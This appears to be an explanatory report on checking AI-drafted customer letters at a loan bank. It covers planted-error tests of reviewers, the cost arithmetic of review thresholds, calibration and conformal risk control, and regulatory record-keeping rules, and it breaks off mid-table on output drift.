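A bank can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by using software to add letters with known errors to each reviewer's pile and record how many she stops. The software also has to intercept any she approves, so that none reaches a customer. Airports do something similar when they project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

*DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a paper on AI systems for scientific research, describes an experiment in which machine-learning researchers had an hour to find 36 errors planted in an AI-generated paper. They were also given the paper's code, and some had AI tools for auditing the work. Everyone received the same errors, so differences in scores were not due to some people having an easier set. But the participants knew they were looking for errors, and the paper contained many of them, so a bank that tested its staff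 this way would probably overestimate how well they catch errors in routine work.

At the loan bank, seven reviewers each read about 93 flagged letters a day. If the bank adds two letters with known errors to each reviewer's daily pile, every reviewer will have seen 50 of them after five working weeks. A reviewer who catches 40 has a measured detection rate of 80%, but with only 50 letters, her true rate could be from about 67% to 89%. The bank can safely conclude that a reviewer who catches 20 needs help, but not that one who catches 42 is better than one who catches 38.

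A weekly sample of 300 unflagged letters contains about one real error, so adding ten planted errors raises the share of wrong letters from about 0.4% to 3.6%. This may keep reviewers more alert, which is good for customers but makes the measured catch rate higher than it would be if errors were as rare as usual.

The measured rate also improves the bank's estimate of how many wrong letters go out. Suppose reviewers find four real errors in 1,200 unflagged letters over a month, and they catch 80% of planted ones. The best estimate is then five real errors in the 1,200, or about 39 wrong letters a day among all 9,350. These figures are reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, so the best source of planted errors is letters that earlier reviewers wrongly approved.

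Planted errors also give reviewers feedback on their work. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals complained that they got no feedback on whether AI-supported decisions turned out well. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance. A reviewer who learns the same afternoon that she approved a letter with the wrong fee can change how she reviews the next day. The bank should tell staff that it plants errors, because secret tests would make them distrust both the tests and the manager.

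### Other remedies

The best-supported remedy for over-reliance is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the model's output. *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment cited in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), tested "cognitive forcing functions", which are steps that make people think before they accept a machine's answer. It found that these steps can reduce over-reliance.

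A field experiment in lending supports the same conclusion. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports that structured disagreement between people and an algorithm reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals. The gains came from corrections where the two disagreed, and overall approval standards did not change. Disagreement is useful only if the person's view doesn't come from the algorithm, which supports having the loan bank's credit officers decide before they see the model's recommendation.

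Limiting the length of the queue makes sense, but the evidence for it comes from individual incidents. The FCA found that the desk that normally watched Citigroup's internal orders was understaffed, with a post unfilled for a year. The Prudential Regulation Authority describes an earlier incident, in May 2018, when staff handled alerts in sequence because the software didn't rank them by size or urgency. They didn't see the alert for a rejected sell order until after the market's closing auction, and the firm lost $2.7 million. Both incidents suggest that a firm should limit how much each person has to watch and put the most serious cases first. To find out whether a reviewer can carefully read 60 letters a day, or 90, the loan bank would still have to compare detection rates for planted errors at different workloads.

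The evidence is weakest for requiring reviewers to give reasons. Citigroup's trader could dismiss 646 warnings with one click, and having to explain why a $58 million order had set off so many might have prompted a second look. But people can write empty reasons, as the language model in the Santander experiment did when it escalated cases. Firms also tend to ask for a reason only when a reviewer overrides the model, which makes agreeing easier and could increase deference. The loan bank could instead ask every reviewer, whether or not they agree with the draft, to select the line in the contract or ledger that they based their decision on. That takes a few seconds, and staff can check later whether the line supports the decision.

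Clear rules on when to override would also help. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed asked for such guidance, and said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. A reviewer will probably clear the queue if she thinks her manager wants that.

### What happens in real firms

Some of the best evidence from a real lender concerns LendingClub, an online loan company that randomly selects some borrowers for staff to verify. *Second Opinions* compared borrowers whose observable credit profiles were identical. Those whom staff had reviewed paid significantly higher interest rates, and the increases helped predict defaults even after the researchers accounted for the algorithm's prediction. The reviewers had evidently found information that the algorithm lacked, which is the main argument for human approval. The study does not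 measure how many of the algorithm's mistakes the reviewers missed.

An accounting experiment may soon offer more direct evidence. In *Human + AI in Accounting*, Choi and Xie (2025) registered a study in which about 300 accountants would categorise transactions and reconcile accounts, some with AI help and some without. They planned to examine errors as well as productivity. These tasks are much closer to a bank's daily work than predicting incomes is, although using AI to do a reconciliation is a different job from approving a finished one.

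*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) calls it "an open question" whether people can reliably identify hallucinations in text that language models write. In its study, ChatGPT Codex 5.2 wrote code for a statistical analysis, and some of the results were so far off that their spread ran into the billions, while human analysts' results varied by a few hundredths. Reviewers can miss even very large errors, as two people at Citigroup did with an $81 trillion error.

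The Citigroup cases can't supply a detection rate either. They became public because the checks failed, and banks don't publicize the mistaken payments that approvers stop. Banks seldom release figures on the share of errors their reviewers catch, and many may not have them, because calculating that share also requires knowing how many errors the reviewers missed. The 80% used for the loan bank's reviewers is therefore a guess. Planting two letters a day in each pile would replace it with a measurement in about five weeks and take roughly ten minutes of each reviewer's day.

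## Setting thresholds: false alarms, missed errors and reviewers' time

The four views also lead to different thresholds. Someone who trusts monitoring will send reviewers fewer drafts than someone who trusts the reviewers, and will accept more errors. The loan bank can work out a sensible threshold from a few numbers, most of which it can measure.

### A day's review, in numbers

Suppose the bank has improved its checker, which now catches 90% of wrong drafts instead of 80% and still flags 5% of correct ones. Reviewers spend three minutes on each flagged draft and catch 70% of the wrong drafts among those flagged.

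Of the day's 10,000 drafts, 200 are wrong. The checker flags 180 of these and 490 of the 9,800 correct drafts, so about 27% of its 670 flags are right. Reading them takes 33.5 hours. The checker misses 20 wrong drafts and reviewers approve another 54, so customers get 74 wrong replies. In general, the number of wrong replies sent is

wrong drafts × (1 − checker's recall × reviewers' detection rate) = 200 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.7) = 74.

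The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Flags a day | Review hours | Wrong replies sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 670 | 33.5 | 74 |
| 1% of drafts are wrong, not 2% | 585 | 29.3 | 37 |
| 4% of drafts are wrong | 840 | 42.0 | 148 |
| Checker catches 80% | 650 | 32.5 | 88 |
| Checker catches 100% | 690 | 34.5 | 60 |
| Reviewers catch 50% | 670 | 33.5 | 110 |
| Reviewers catch 90% | 670 | 33.5 | 38 |
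| Checker flags 2% of correct drafts | 376 | 18.8 | 74 |
| Checker flags 10% of correct drafts | 1,160 | 58.0 | 74 |

The drafting model's error rate matters most. Halving it halves the number of wrong replies and saves four hours of review. A perfect checker would still leave 60 wrong replies, because reviewers would approve 30% of what it caught. Reviewers would have to catch about 91% of wrong drafts to match the effect of halving the error rate, and no experiment has shown that bank staff do that. This favours preventing errors, for example by having code insert the payoff figure instead of the model.

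Reviewers matter more than the checker in this example only because their correction rate starts lower than the checker's detection rate. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on US food-assistance payments, with the AI's detection rate and the reviewers' correction rate both starting at 80%. Changing one rate to 60% or 100% had almost the same effect as making the same change to the other. When people reviewed only the cases that the AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions met the study's target with either rate at 60%, and 21 met it with either at 100%. When ordinary review also covered unflagged cases, 24 or 25 met it at 60%, depending on which rate changed, and 27 met it at 100%.

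The last two rows assume that reviewers stay equally careful as false alarms increase, so extra review time is the only harm they show. If doubling the false alarms lowered reviewers' detection rate from 70% to 60%, customers would get 92 wrong replies instead of 74.

When any check can flag a draft, adding checks raises both recall and false alarms. If a second checker were as good as the first and their errors were unrelated, the pair would catch 99% of wrong drafts and flag 9.75% of correct ones. Review would take about 58 hours a day, and wrong replies would fall only from 74 to 61. If the two checkers' errors overlapped as much as those of Kohli's models, wrong replies would fall only to 66. Five checks with unrelated errors would flag 22.6% of correct drafts, and reading those drafts alone would take 111 hours a day.

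### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that a draft is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong draft goes out, *c* the cost of a review and *r* the share of wrong drafts that reviewers catch. Releasing the draft without review has an expected cost of *pL*. With a review, the bank pays *c*, and the error still gets out if the reviewer misses it, so the expected cost is *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. Review is cheaper when

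c + p(1 − r)L < pL, which simplifies to p > c / (r × L).

If a wrong reply costs $500 on average and reviewers catch 70% of errors, reviewing a wrong draft avoids an average loss of $350. If each review costs $4, including the delay to the customer, the bank should review any draft with more than a 4 / 350, or about 1.1%, chance of being wrong.

The average draft has a 2% chance of being wrong, so without a checker the bank should review all 10,000 drafts. This would cost $40,000 a day, plus $30,000 for the 60 errors that reviewers miss. With the checker, flagged drafts have a 27% chance of being wrong and unflagged ones about 0.2%. Reviewing only the flagged drafts costs $2,680, plus $37,000 for the 74 errors that go out. The total is about $40,000 a day instead of $70,000.

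Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, trace this kind of comparison to C. K. Chow's work on classifiers that can decline to decide. They add that reviewing a group of cases improves accuracy only if reviewers are right more often on those cases than the model is. In their test on predicting when a river would be too warm for salmon, reviewers needed an accuracy of about 93% to meet that condition.

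Reviewers can also make correct drafts wrong. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a similar rule that accounts for the chance of error remaining after review, and recommends counting correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change. If the loan bank's reviewers introduced an error into 0.5% of the correct drafts they read, the threshold would rise from 1.1% to about 1.8%.

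A busy queue also raises the threshold, because each review delays the drafts behind it. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds the cost of this delay to the cost of reviewing. If the delay cost $6 a draft, the loan bank's threshold would be 2.9%. The delay is a good reason to review fewer drafts on a busy day, but if the queue is always full, the bank should compare the cost of the delay with the cost of more staff.

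A reviewer can also check part of a draft. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on drafts in which each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error wasted 10 hours. Checking a whole draft took nine lookups, so a full check saved time on average when the chance of error was above 27/600, or 4.5%. But a single lookup caught 32% of the planted errors, because the reviewer tended to pick the suspicious line. By the same arithmetic, one lookup saves time on average when the chance of error is above about 1.6%. The 32% figure is rough because it comes from only 25 faulty drafts. Still, for drafts of moderate risk, the loan bank could try having the reviewer check only the line about the fee.

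### One threshold for a greeting and a payoff figure

The $500 is an average over mistakes with very different costs. With the review cost fixed at $4 and the detection rate at 70%, the threshold depends heavily on how much the error would cost.

| Possible error | Loss if it goes out | Review if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy greeting | $1 | Never |
| Wrong answer to a routine query | $20 | 29% |
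| Wrong payoff figure | $500 | 1.1% |
| Wrong deadline in a hardship letter | $5,000 | 0.11% |

For the greeting, the formula gives 571%, so a review would cost more than it could save even if the greeting were certainly wrong. A single 1.1% threshold would fill the queue with greetings and still release hardship letters with a 1% chance of a ruinous mistake. The bank should therefore score each part of a draft separately and send the draft to a person if any part exceeds its own threshold.

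The harm from an error can also depend on which answer is wrong. Yu and colleagues assumed that missing a dangerously warm day was 100 times as bad as having to do a review, and that a false alarm was three times as bad. If the reviewer is always right, a prediction of "safe" is then worth reviewing when its chance of error is above 1%, and a prediction of "too warm" only when it is above 33%. At the loan bank, "no fee applies" might need a lower threshold than "a fee applies" if customers lose more by relying on it when it is wrong.

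The bank has to set these thresholds outside the model. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested how models responded when told of increasing penalties for wrong answers. Their stated confidence hardly changed, which is reasonable because a penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. But the models also didn't decline more questions as the penalty rose, even when their stated confidence implied that they should.

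### Turning scores into probabilities

The cost rule works only if *p* is a calibrated probability, so that, for example, about 3% of the drafts rated 3% likely to be wrong are wrong. A score can rank drafts perfectly without being calibrated. Halving every score would leave the order unchanged, but the bank would then release many drafts it should review. *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026) argues that a fixed threshold corresponds to a controlled error rate only if the score is calibrated.

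A risk score can rank predictions better and still lead to higher costs. Yu and colleagues built a score from six kinds of signal, and it separated right from wrong predictions slightly better than the model's plain confidence did. But it sent 44% of days to review, compared with 31% for plain confidence, and cost 0.567 review units a day, compared with 0.416. The decisions that raised the cost depended on distinguishing risks just below 1% from those just above it, and the researchers had only 1,195 examples to learn from.

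The simplest way to calibrate a score is to have staff check a large set of past drafts, group them by score, and use each group's observed error rate. If 40 of 1,000 drafts that the checker rated "98% sure" are wrong, the chance of error is 4%, and the bank should review any payoff figure with that rating. The groups have to be large. If 11 of the 1,000 are wrong, the true rate could be from about 0.6% to 2.0%, a range that includes the threshold.

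A model's stated confidence is a poor basis for a threshold. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence predicts whether a model will stick with its choice better than it predicts whether the choice is right.

In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, tested an alternative on three public collections of invoices and order forms. They wanted to approve the values read from such documents without a person checking each one. Two vision-language models, which read page images, extracted each value and rated their own confidence. A separate program then collected three kinds of evidence: whether the print was legible and matched a conventional text scan, whether the value was where that field appears on similar documents, and whether it passed format and arithmetic rules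 and matched the other model's answer. A small statistical model combined these into one probability.

The table gives the share of fields each method could approve automatically while keeping errors among the approved fields at or below a target. For stated confidence, it shows the better of the two models' results.

| Documents | Method | 5% target | 10% target | 20% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
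| Real invoices | Stated confidence | 0.3% | 1.6% | 12.2% |
| Real invoices | Combined score | 28.1% | 49.4% | 66.5% |
| Synthetic invoices | Stated confidence | 1.4% | 7.0% | 18.1% |
| Synthetic invoices | Combined score | 68.4% | 72.3% | 81.6% |
| Advertising order forms | Stated confidence | 1.5% | 2.9% | 10.4% |
| Advertising order forms | Combined score | 41.3% | 70.8% | 83.8% |

In one case, a model mistook a page's print time for the invoice date and was 94% confident. The combined score gave that value an 8% chance of being right. Asking the model the same question five times didn't help, because it often repeated the same mistake. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) similarly found that, when extracting fields from documents, document quality alone predicted errors better than the model's internal uncertainty did.

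This is good evidence for building a score from information outside the model, but the error targets are far too loose for a payoff figure. Even the strictest allows one in 20 approved values to be wrong, while the loan bank's threshold for reviewing a payoff figure is 1.1%. The method is also weakest on document layouts it has never seen. Jin and colleagues expect these to be rare in a bank, where the same forms recur, and would send them to human reviewers.

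### Methods that promise a limit on errors

A calibrated score can still be off if the bank's sample was unrepresentative by chance. Some methods allow for this when they set the threshold, and escalate any case that doesn't meet it. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies one such method to models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. A cheap model judges first and passes the case to a stronger one if its confidence is below a threshold. If no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict, and a firm can send the case to a person.

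To set the threshold, they compared the models' verdicts with human judgments on 500 examples. They started with the strictest threshold and loosened it gradually, each time calculating the highest error rate that the sample could not rule out. They stopped before that rate went above the target. If the loan bank wanted at most 1% of released drafts to be wrong, a threshold that released 450 sample drafts, two of them wrong, would fail. The observed error rate is 0.4%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 1.4%.

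The method guarantees, with at least 90% probability over the choice of sample, that the system's verdicts will agree with the majority of people at the target rate. In 1,000 trials on chatbot conversations with a target of 85%, it met the target 91.0% of the time and gave a verdict on 63.2% of cases. Choosing the loosest threshold that met the target on the sample, with no allowance for chance variation, succeeded only 54.4% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge. A bank that adjusts its threshold until the test results just pass is using much the same approach.

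Conformal risk control is a related family of methods that works with any bounded measure of loss, such as the share of fields in a record that are wrong. It makes no assumption about how good the model or its score is. In its basic form, it guarantees only that the average loss, over many repetitions of drawing a sample and setting a threshold, will stay within the target. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses a stricter form, whose guarantee holds with at least 90% probability for each sample.

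A poor score doesn't break the promise, but it means that more cases go to people. Kotte gives a minimum for how many. If a share *μ* of all outputs is wrong and the target is a smaller share *α*, even a perfect score must escalate at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them. To get from 2% wrong to 0.5%, the loan bank would have to hold back at least 151 of its 10,000 drafts. On the real invoices that Jin and colleagues used, one of the two models got 53.8% of values right, so no score could have approved more than about 60% of them at the 10% target. The combined score approved 42.6% for that model. Much of the review work therefore came from the extraction errors themselves, and only a better extraction model could remove it.

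The limit counts all errors equally, however serious they are. The bank could keep its overall error rate within 1% even if 90 of the day's 100 hardship letters were wrong, provided the other released replies were right. Each serious type of error therefore needs its own limit and sample. Lonkar adds that 95% confidence in each limit doesn't give 95% confidence that all of them hold.

### What the promise costs on real receipts

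In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, Gurram (2026) tested these guarantees on 800 shop receipts. Claude Sonnet 5 extracted 13,859 fields from the receipts' text, and 49.0% were correct. The target error rate among accepted fields was 10%, and Gurram repeated the test on 40 random splits of the receipts.

The usual procedure went wrong in three ways. First, a receipt that is difficult for the model tends to produce several wrong fields, so the sample contained only about half as much information as its size implied. Second, fitting the score and setting the threshold on the same fields made the score look better than it was, and the error rate came out above 10% in 95% of the divisions. Third, one signal was blank by mistake in an early version of the data, which gave large groups of fields identical scores. A threshold must accept or reject all the fields in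 such a group together, so almost no field could pass under a strict guarantee.

After fixing these problems, Gurram compared promises of different strengths.

| Promise | Fields accepted | Average error rate among them | Divisions above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10% wrong on average | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| At most 10% wrong with 90% confidence, if fields err independently | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
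| The same, with a correction for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| At most 10% wrong per receipt, on average, with 90% confidence | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

Buyers are most likely to misread the first promise. It kept the average just under 10%, but nearly half of the divisions went over. A bank has only one live system, so an average under 10% does not ensure that its own system will stay under. Only the last promise makes assumptions that fit the way errors cluster, but it accepted nothing in 47.5% of the divisions. Some of the drop from the first row to the others comes from a simpler score, so the table overstates the effect of a stronger promise.

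The real error rates were probably lower, because the automatic answer key had marked many correct values as errors. When three people rechecked 149 fields accepted under the first guarantee, they found only two wrong. But while a receipt has one correct total, two loan officers can disagree about whether a letter is misleading, so a guarantee for letters can be no more reliable than the labels it is based on.

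### When the drafts change

All these methods assume exchangeability, which roughly means that new cases come from the same mix as the sample. If the loan bank sets its thresholds in May and launches a new type of loan in June, the guarantee doesn't cover letters about the new loan. A supplier's model update can also invalidate the guarantee, even if customers ask the same questions.

Thresholds may still work after small changes in the outputs being checked. Jung and colleagues set their thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another, and the method still met its target more than 90% of the time.

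Kotte tested a much bigger change by setting thresholds on one dataset and using them on another. The error rate among released outputs exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 cases. This was close to a worst case, because models got 40% to 84% of the new data wrong. Continually adjusting the threshold in response to errors also failed in 14 of 16 cases.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) presented medical and maths questions in orders chosen to be difficult. A fixed threshold missed its target in 14 of 16 set-ups, and conformal risk control missed its target in 4. But conformal risk control answered no questions in 9 of the 16, which accounts for some of its success.

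The method that passed all 16 of Kotte's transfers was given the right answer for every case, including those it had held back. Kotte proves that a method that learns only from the outputs it releases can't guarantee the target under arbitrary change unless it releases nothing. The loan bank gets some of the missing information when reviewers decide escalated drafts, but only if it records whether each draft was wrong. Recording "approved" or "edited" isn't enough, because reviewers miss errors and reword good drafts.

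When the bank retests its checker after a change, it should also label a new sample of live drafts and use it to reset the thresholds. Until that sample is ready, it should escalate more drafts. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) suggests watching for drift and recalculating the threshold when the drift passes a preset limit. Recalculating takes little computation, but staff need time to label the drafts.

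### Why checks get looser

False alarms are easy to count because a reviewer checks each one. The loan bank's 490 a day take 24.5 hours to review, and the reviewers complain about them. The 20 wrong drafts that the checker misses go unrecorded unless a customer complains or someone finds one in a random sample of released replies.

Suppose a manager loosens the checker so that it flags 3% of correct drafts instead of 5%, and its recall falls from 90% to 80%. The queue shrinks from 670 drafts a day to 454, which saves the bank $864 a day on reviews. But wrong replies rise from 74 a day to 88, and the 14 extra errors cost $7,000 a day at $500 each. The loss is hard to notice because the share of flags that are right rises from 27% to 35%, which looks like progress, and the weekly sample of 300 unflagged replies would contain 1.3 errors on average instead of 0.6, a difference too small to distinguish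 from chance. Another manager could therefore loosen the checker again the next year for the same reasons.

U.S. Bank did something similar with software that looks for money laundering, long before language models. FinCEN, the US Treasury unit that polices financial crime, reported in its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) that the bank limited the number of alerts its software produced. An employee noted that the number was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels". The bank had about 30 investigators and, in 2012, more than $340 billion in assets.

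Staff also ran a good test of the limits by investigating a sample of alerts just below the cut-off, which nobody would normally have investigated. In November 2011 they concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed this way over the past year had led to a report of suspicious activity. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank instead stopped the testing in April 2012. After a later review, mostly of six-month periods, it filed 1,528 late reports because of the suppressed alerts. FinCEN announced a $185 million penalty for this and other failings, and later fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer, Michael LaFontaine, $450,000.

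The loan bank should run the same test and keep running it. A random sample estimates how many errors get through in total, but the drafts just below the threshold show whether the threshold is in the right place. For payoff figures, about 1.1% of those drafts should be wrong. If staff carefully check 300 of them, which takes about 15 hours, they should find three or four errors. If they find nine, the error rate is probably closer to 3%. At that rate, skipping the review of one of these drafts saves $4 but adds about $10.50 in expected losses.

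## What regulated firms must record, and what a usable audit trail contains

FinCEN's case against U.S. Bank drew on the bank's own findings from its tests below the alert limit. A firm's records can be used against it, but without these records nobody could have worked out how much the bank was missing because of the limit.

Supporters of the four views would keep different records because they disagree about what proves that a check worked. Supporters of fixed rules want the rule's version and inputs, so that anyone can run it again. Supporters of checker models want the checker's verdicts and its results on test drafts. Supporters of human approval want the reviewer's name, decision and reason, while supporters of monitoring want the samples and a record of what the bank did about them. The law requires less than any of these groups would like, and most of its requirements come from rules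 that do not mention AI.

### US guidance that leaves language models out

From 2011, US banks managed model risk under joint guidance that the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7, which regulators replaced in April 2026. The OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative and agentic AI from the new guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

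At the loan bank, the guidance doesn't cover the drafting model or the checker model, because both are generative. It doesn't cover the payoff rule either, because that is arithmetic in code. It probably covers only the small statistical formula that turns the checker's signals into a chance of error. Even for that formula, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC won't criticise a bank for not following it. The OCC expects the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

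American Banker concludes that bankers will have to answer many questions about AI, especially about agents, on their own. The regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use these systems, which may eventually lead to firmer guidance.

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), its November framework for examining banks' use of AI, fills part of the gap. One of its six pillars is assurance, or evidence that controls keep working, which includes documentation and auditability. The framework doesn't bind banks, and the OCC doesn't expect them to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). A sensible bank will still read it to see what questions it may have to answer.

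Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine examination, mainly to find out what banks are doing. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes new standards that make it harder for examiners to object to poor paperwork and are meant to turn their attention from process and documentation to material financial risks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap these limits because they could obstruct oversight of risks that AI creates.

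For now, a US bank probably won't get into trouble just for having incomplete AI logs, but it will if a customer or a court asks why it did something and it can't answer.

### Duties that apply whoever wrote the text

The clearest duty applies to credit refusals. Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses an application to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. *AI Explainability Documentation* (2026), a guide for compliance staff, cites a 2023 circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that applies this requirement to models of any complexity. The duty is in the regulation, so it would remain if the Bureau withdrew the circular.

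The loan bank therefore has to record the credit officer's reasons at the time she decides. If the bank asks a language model a month later why it turned an applicant down, the model will produce a fluent reason from the file, but that reason may have had nothing to do with the refusal.

Brokers face stricter rules under SEC Rule 17a-4, which requires them to keep the business communications they send and receive. They must store electronic records in a system that either prevents rewriting and erasure or logs every change and deletion, with the time and the person responsible, so that the firm can recreate the original. The rule applies whether a person or a model wrote the message. It is less clear whether it covers a draft that a guardrail blocked, because the broker never sent it.

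FINRA Rule 3110 requires brokers to supervise their staff under written procedures, which include reviewing correspondence. The rule's supplementary material lists what counts as evidence of a review: who reviewed the message, which message it was, the date, and what the firm did about any significant regulatory issue. It also states that merely opening a message is not a sufficient review. FINRA's 2026 oversight report suggests, but does not require, that firms store prompt and output logs and track which model version they used and when.

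### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's binding rules on logging apply only to "high-risk" systems. In lending, these are systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores. If the loan bank operated in the EU, the rules would cover its refusals but not its payoff letters.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to keep those logs, and Article 26 requires the firm using the system to keep any logs it controls. Banks can store them with the records that financial law already requires. The Act gives a detailed list of what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, so a lender has to decide for itself what to record to make a credit decision traceable.

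Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the bank must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A log could help show that they used that authority, for instance by recording overrides.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, because the technical standards were running late. A lender should confirm the date in the current text of the Act before relying on the delay. It should probably build the logs now anyway, since a credit system that goes live this winter will likely still be running in December 2027.

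### Hong Kong, Singapore and the UK

The HKMA announced its "ART" framework, which stands for accountability, resilience and trust, on 15 October 2026. 卢 reports that deputy chief executive Arthur Yuen said the framework gives banks a clear basis for developing and using AI responsibly, through clear responsibilities, resilient operations and effective human oversight. Lai (2026), in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI*, found that the industry welcomed the HKMA's latest paper but that smaller banks could struggle with model governance. Logging is probably one reason, because a small bank that rents its whole chatbot can record only what the supplier lets it see.

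The HKMA's earlier guidelines on generative AI were non-binding but said that boards are accountable for decisions AI makes (Shen, *Hong Kong issues generative AI guidelines to banks to avoid bias*). The regulator's enforcement staff sound less flexible. The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026) quotes executive director Raymond Chan as saying that the HKMA will never accept the excuse that a machine caused the problems it finds with a bank's controls.

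The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) doesn't penalise a firm merely for departing from its October guidelines, which are not law, but it considers how well the firm follows them when assessing the firm's risk. Singapore's separate framework for AI agents, which is voluntary so far, covers what a firm should record.

The UK has mostly relied on existing rules. The FCA's handbook requires firms to keep orderly records that are sufficient for the regulator to check compliance, and this applies to letters whether a model or an employee writes them. The Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk are expectations, not rules. They have applied since May 2024 to banks that calculate their capital with approved internal models.

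A joint project may offer more practical help. 香港中通社's *香港金管局參與開發AI工具包 料明年推出* (2026) reports that the HKMA, the FCA, the Saudi central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are building a toolkit to help banks and regulators assess whether a particular use of AI is reliable. They hope to release it in early 2027.

### The record of one reply

None of these rules lists the fields to record for a payoff letter, so the loan bank has to write its own list. Suppose the customer's message arrives on 22 June, and the checker flags the draft because it says a fee "may" apply. A full record might look like this.

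| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | 4,118 |
| Input | The customer's full message, received 10:02:11, and her account number |
| Retrieved sources | Ledger at 10:02:14: $14,600.00 principal, 6% interest, last payment 10 June. Signed contract, clause 9 (early repayment). Call note, 21 June |
| Drafting model | The supplier's exact version number, with all settings |
| Prompt | Version 14 |
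| Draft | Full text as the model wrote it |
| Fixed rule | Payoff rule 2.1: expected $14,723.00, found $14,723.00, pass |
| Checker model | Exact version number; rubric version 5 |
| Flags | Certainty: fail, "may apply". Omissions: fail, fee ends 5 July |
| Score and threshold | 27% chance of error; review above 1.1% |
| Reviewer | Staff number; opened the case at 11:47:05 |
| What she saw | Screen layout 3: draft, flags, ledger figures, clause 9, link to the call note |
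| What she opened | Clause 9 at 11:47:40; call note not opened |
| Decision | Edited: "may apply" became "applies until 5 July" |
| Reason | Selected clause 9, second sentence |
| Checks after editing | Payoff rule 2.1 and rubric version 5, both pass |
| Final text | Full text as sent at 11:50:20 |

Suppliers often offer a general name that always points to the newest version of a model, so a log that contains only that name won't identify the version that wrote the letter. The ledger figures have to be copies, because a link to the account will show a different balance next week. The threshold belongs beside the score, since a 27% chance of error means little without the threshold the bank used that day. The prompt and the rubric can be kept in a separate store with one copy of each version, provided nobody can edit a version after the bank has used it.

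The bank also needs both the draft and the final text. With only the final text, it couldn't tell whether the model or the reviewer had introduced a mistake.

Companies that responded to the FSB's consultation asked for something similar. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents, asked the FSB for examples of an evidence package, with model versions, prompts, retrieval sources, permissions and human approval points. Certavixx Technologies argued that for systems that plan and act, firms should govern the whole system, including the data and the human decision points, and not only the model. Companies like these may profit from stricter evidence requirements, but they are right to look beyond the model, which had very little to do with the worst problem in record 4,118.

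The bank learns of that problem in July, when the customer complains that she paid too much. The ledger balance was wrong because an earlier payment of hers had gone into a holding account. The record shows that every check worked as intended on the figures it had, and that a call note about the missing payment was one click away but the reviewer didn't open it. A record containing only "approved, 11:50" would not have shown these details. The bank can now refund the customer, show call notes about payments on the screen by default, and search the log for other payoff letters where the reviewer didn't open such a note.

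### Why the bank can't count on regenerating a letter

A bank that stores only the inputs would have to run the model again whenever somebody asks about a letter, and the new text might differ from the original. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), both IBM employees, tested how often repeated runs give the same text. They gave five models three tasks: answering questions about the annual filings of three large banks, writing client summaries in a fixed format, and turning questions into database queries. They ran each task 16 times with each model at each of two temperatures, for 480 runs in total.

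The temperature setting controls how randomly a model picks its next piece of text. At 0, the model always picks the most likely piece, and at 0.2 it sometimes picks another. The table gives the share of runs that produced identical text.

| Model | Document questions, temperature 0 | Document questions, 0.2 | Database queries, 0 | Database queries, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 56.3% | 100% | 100% |
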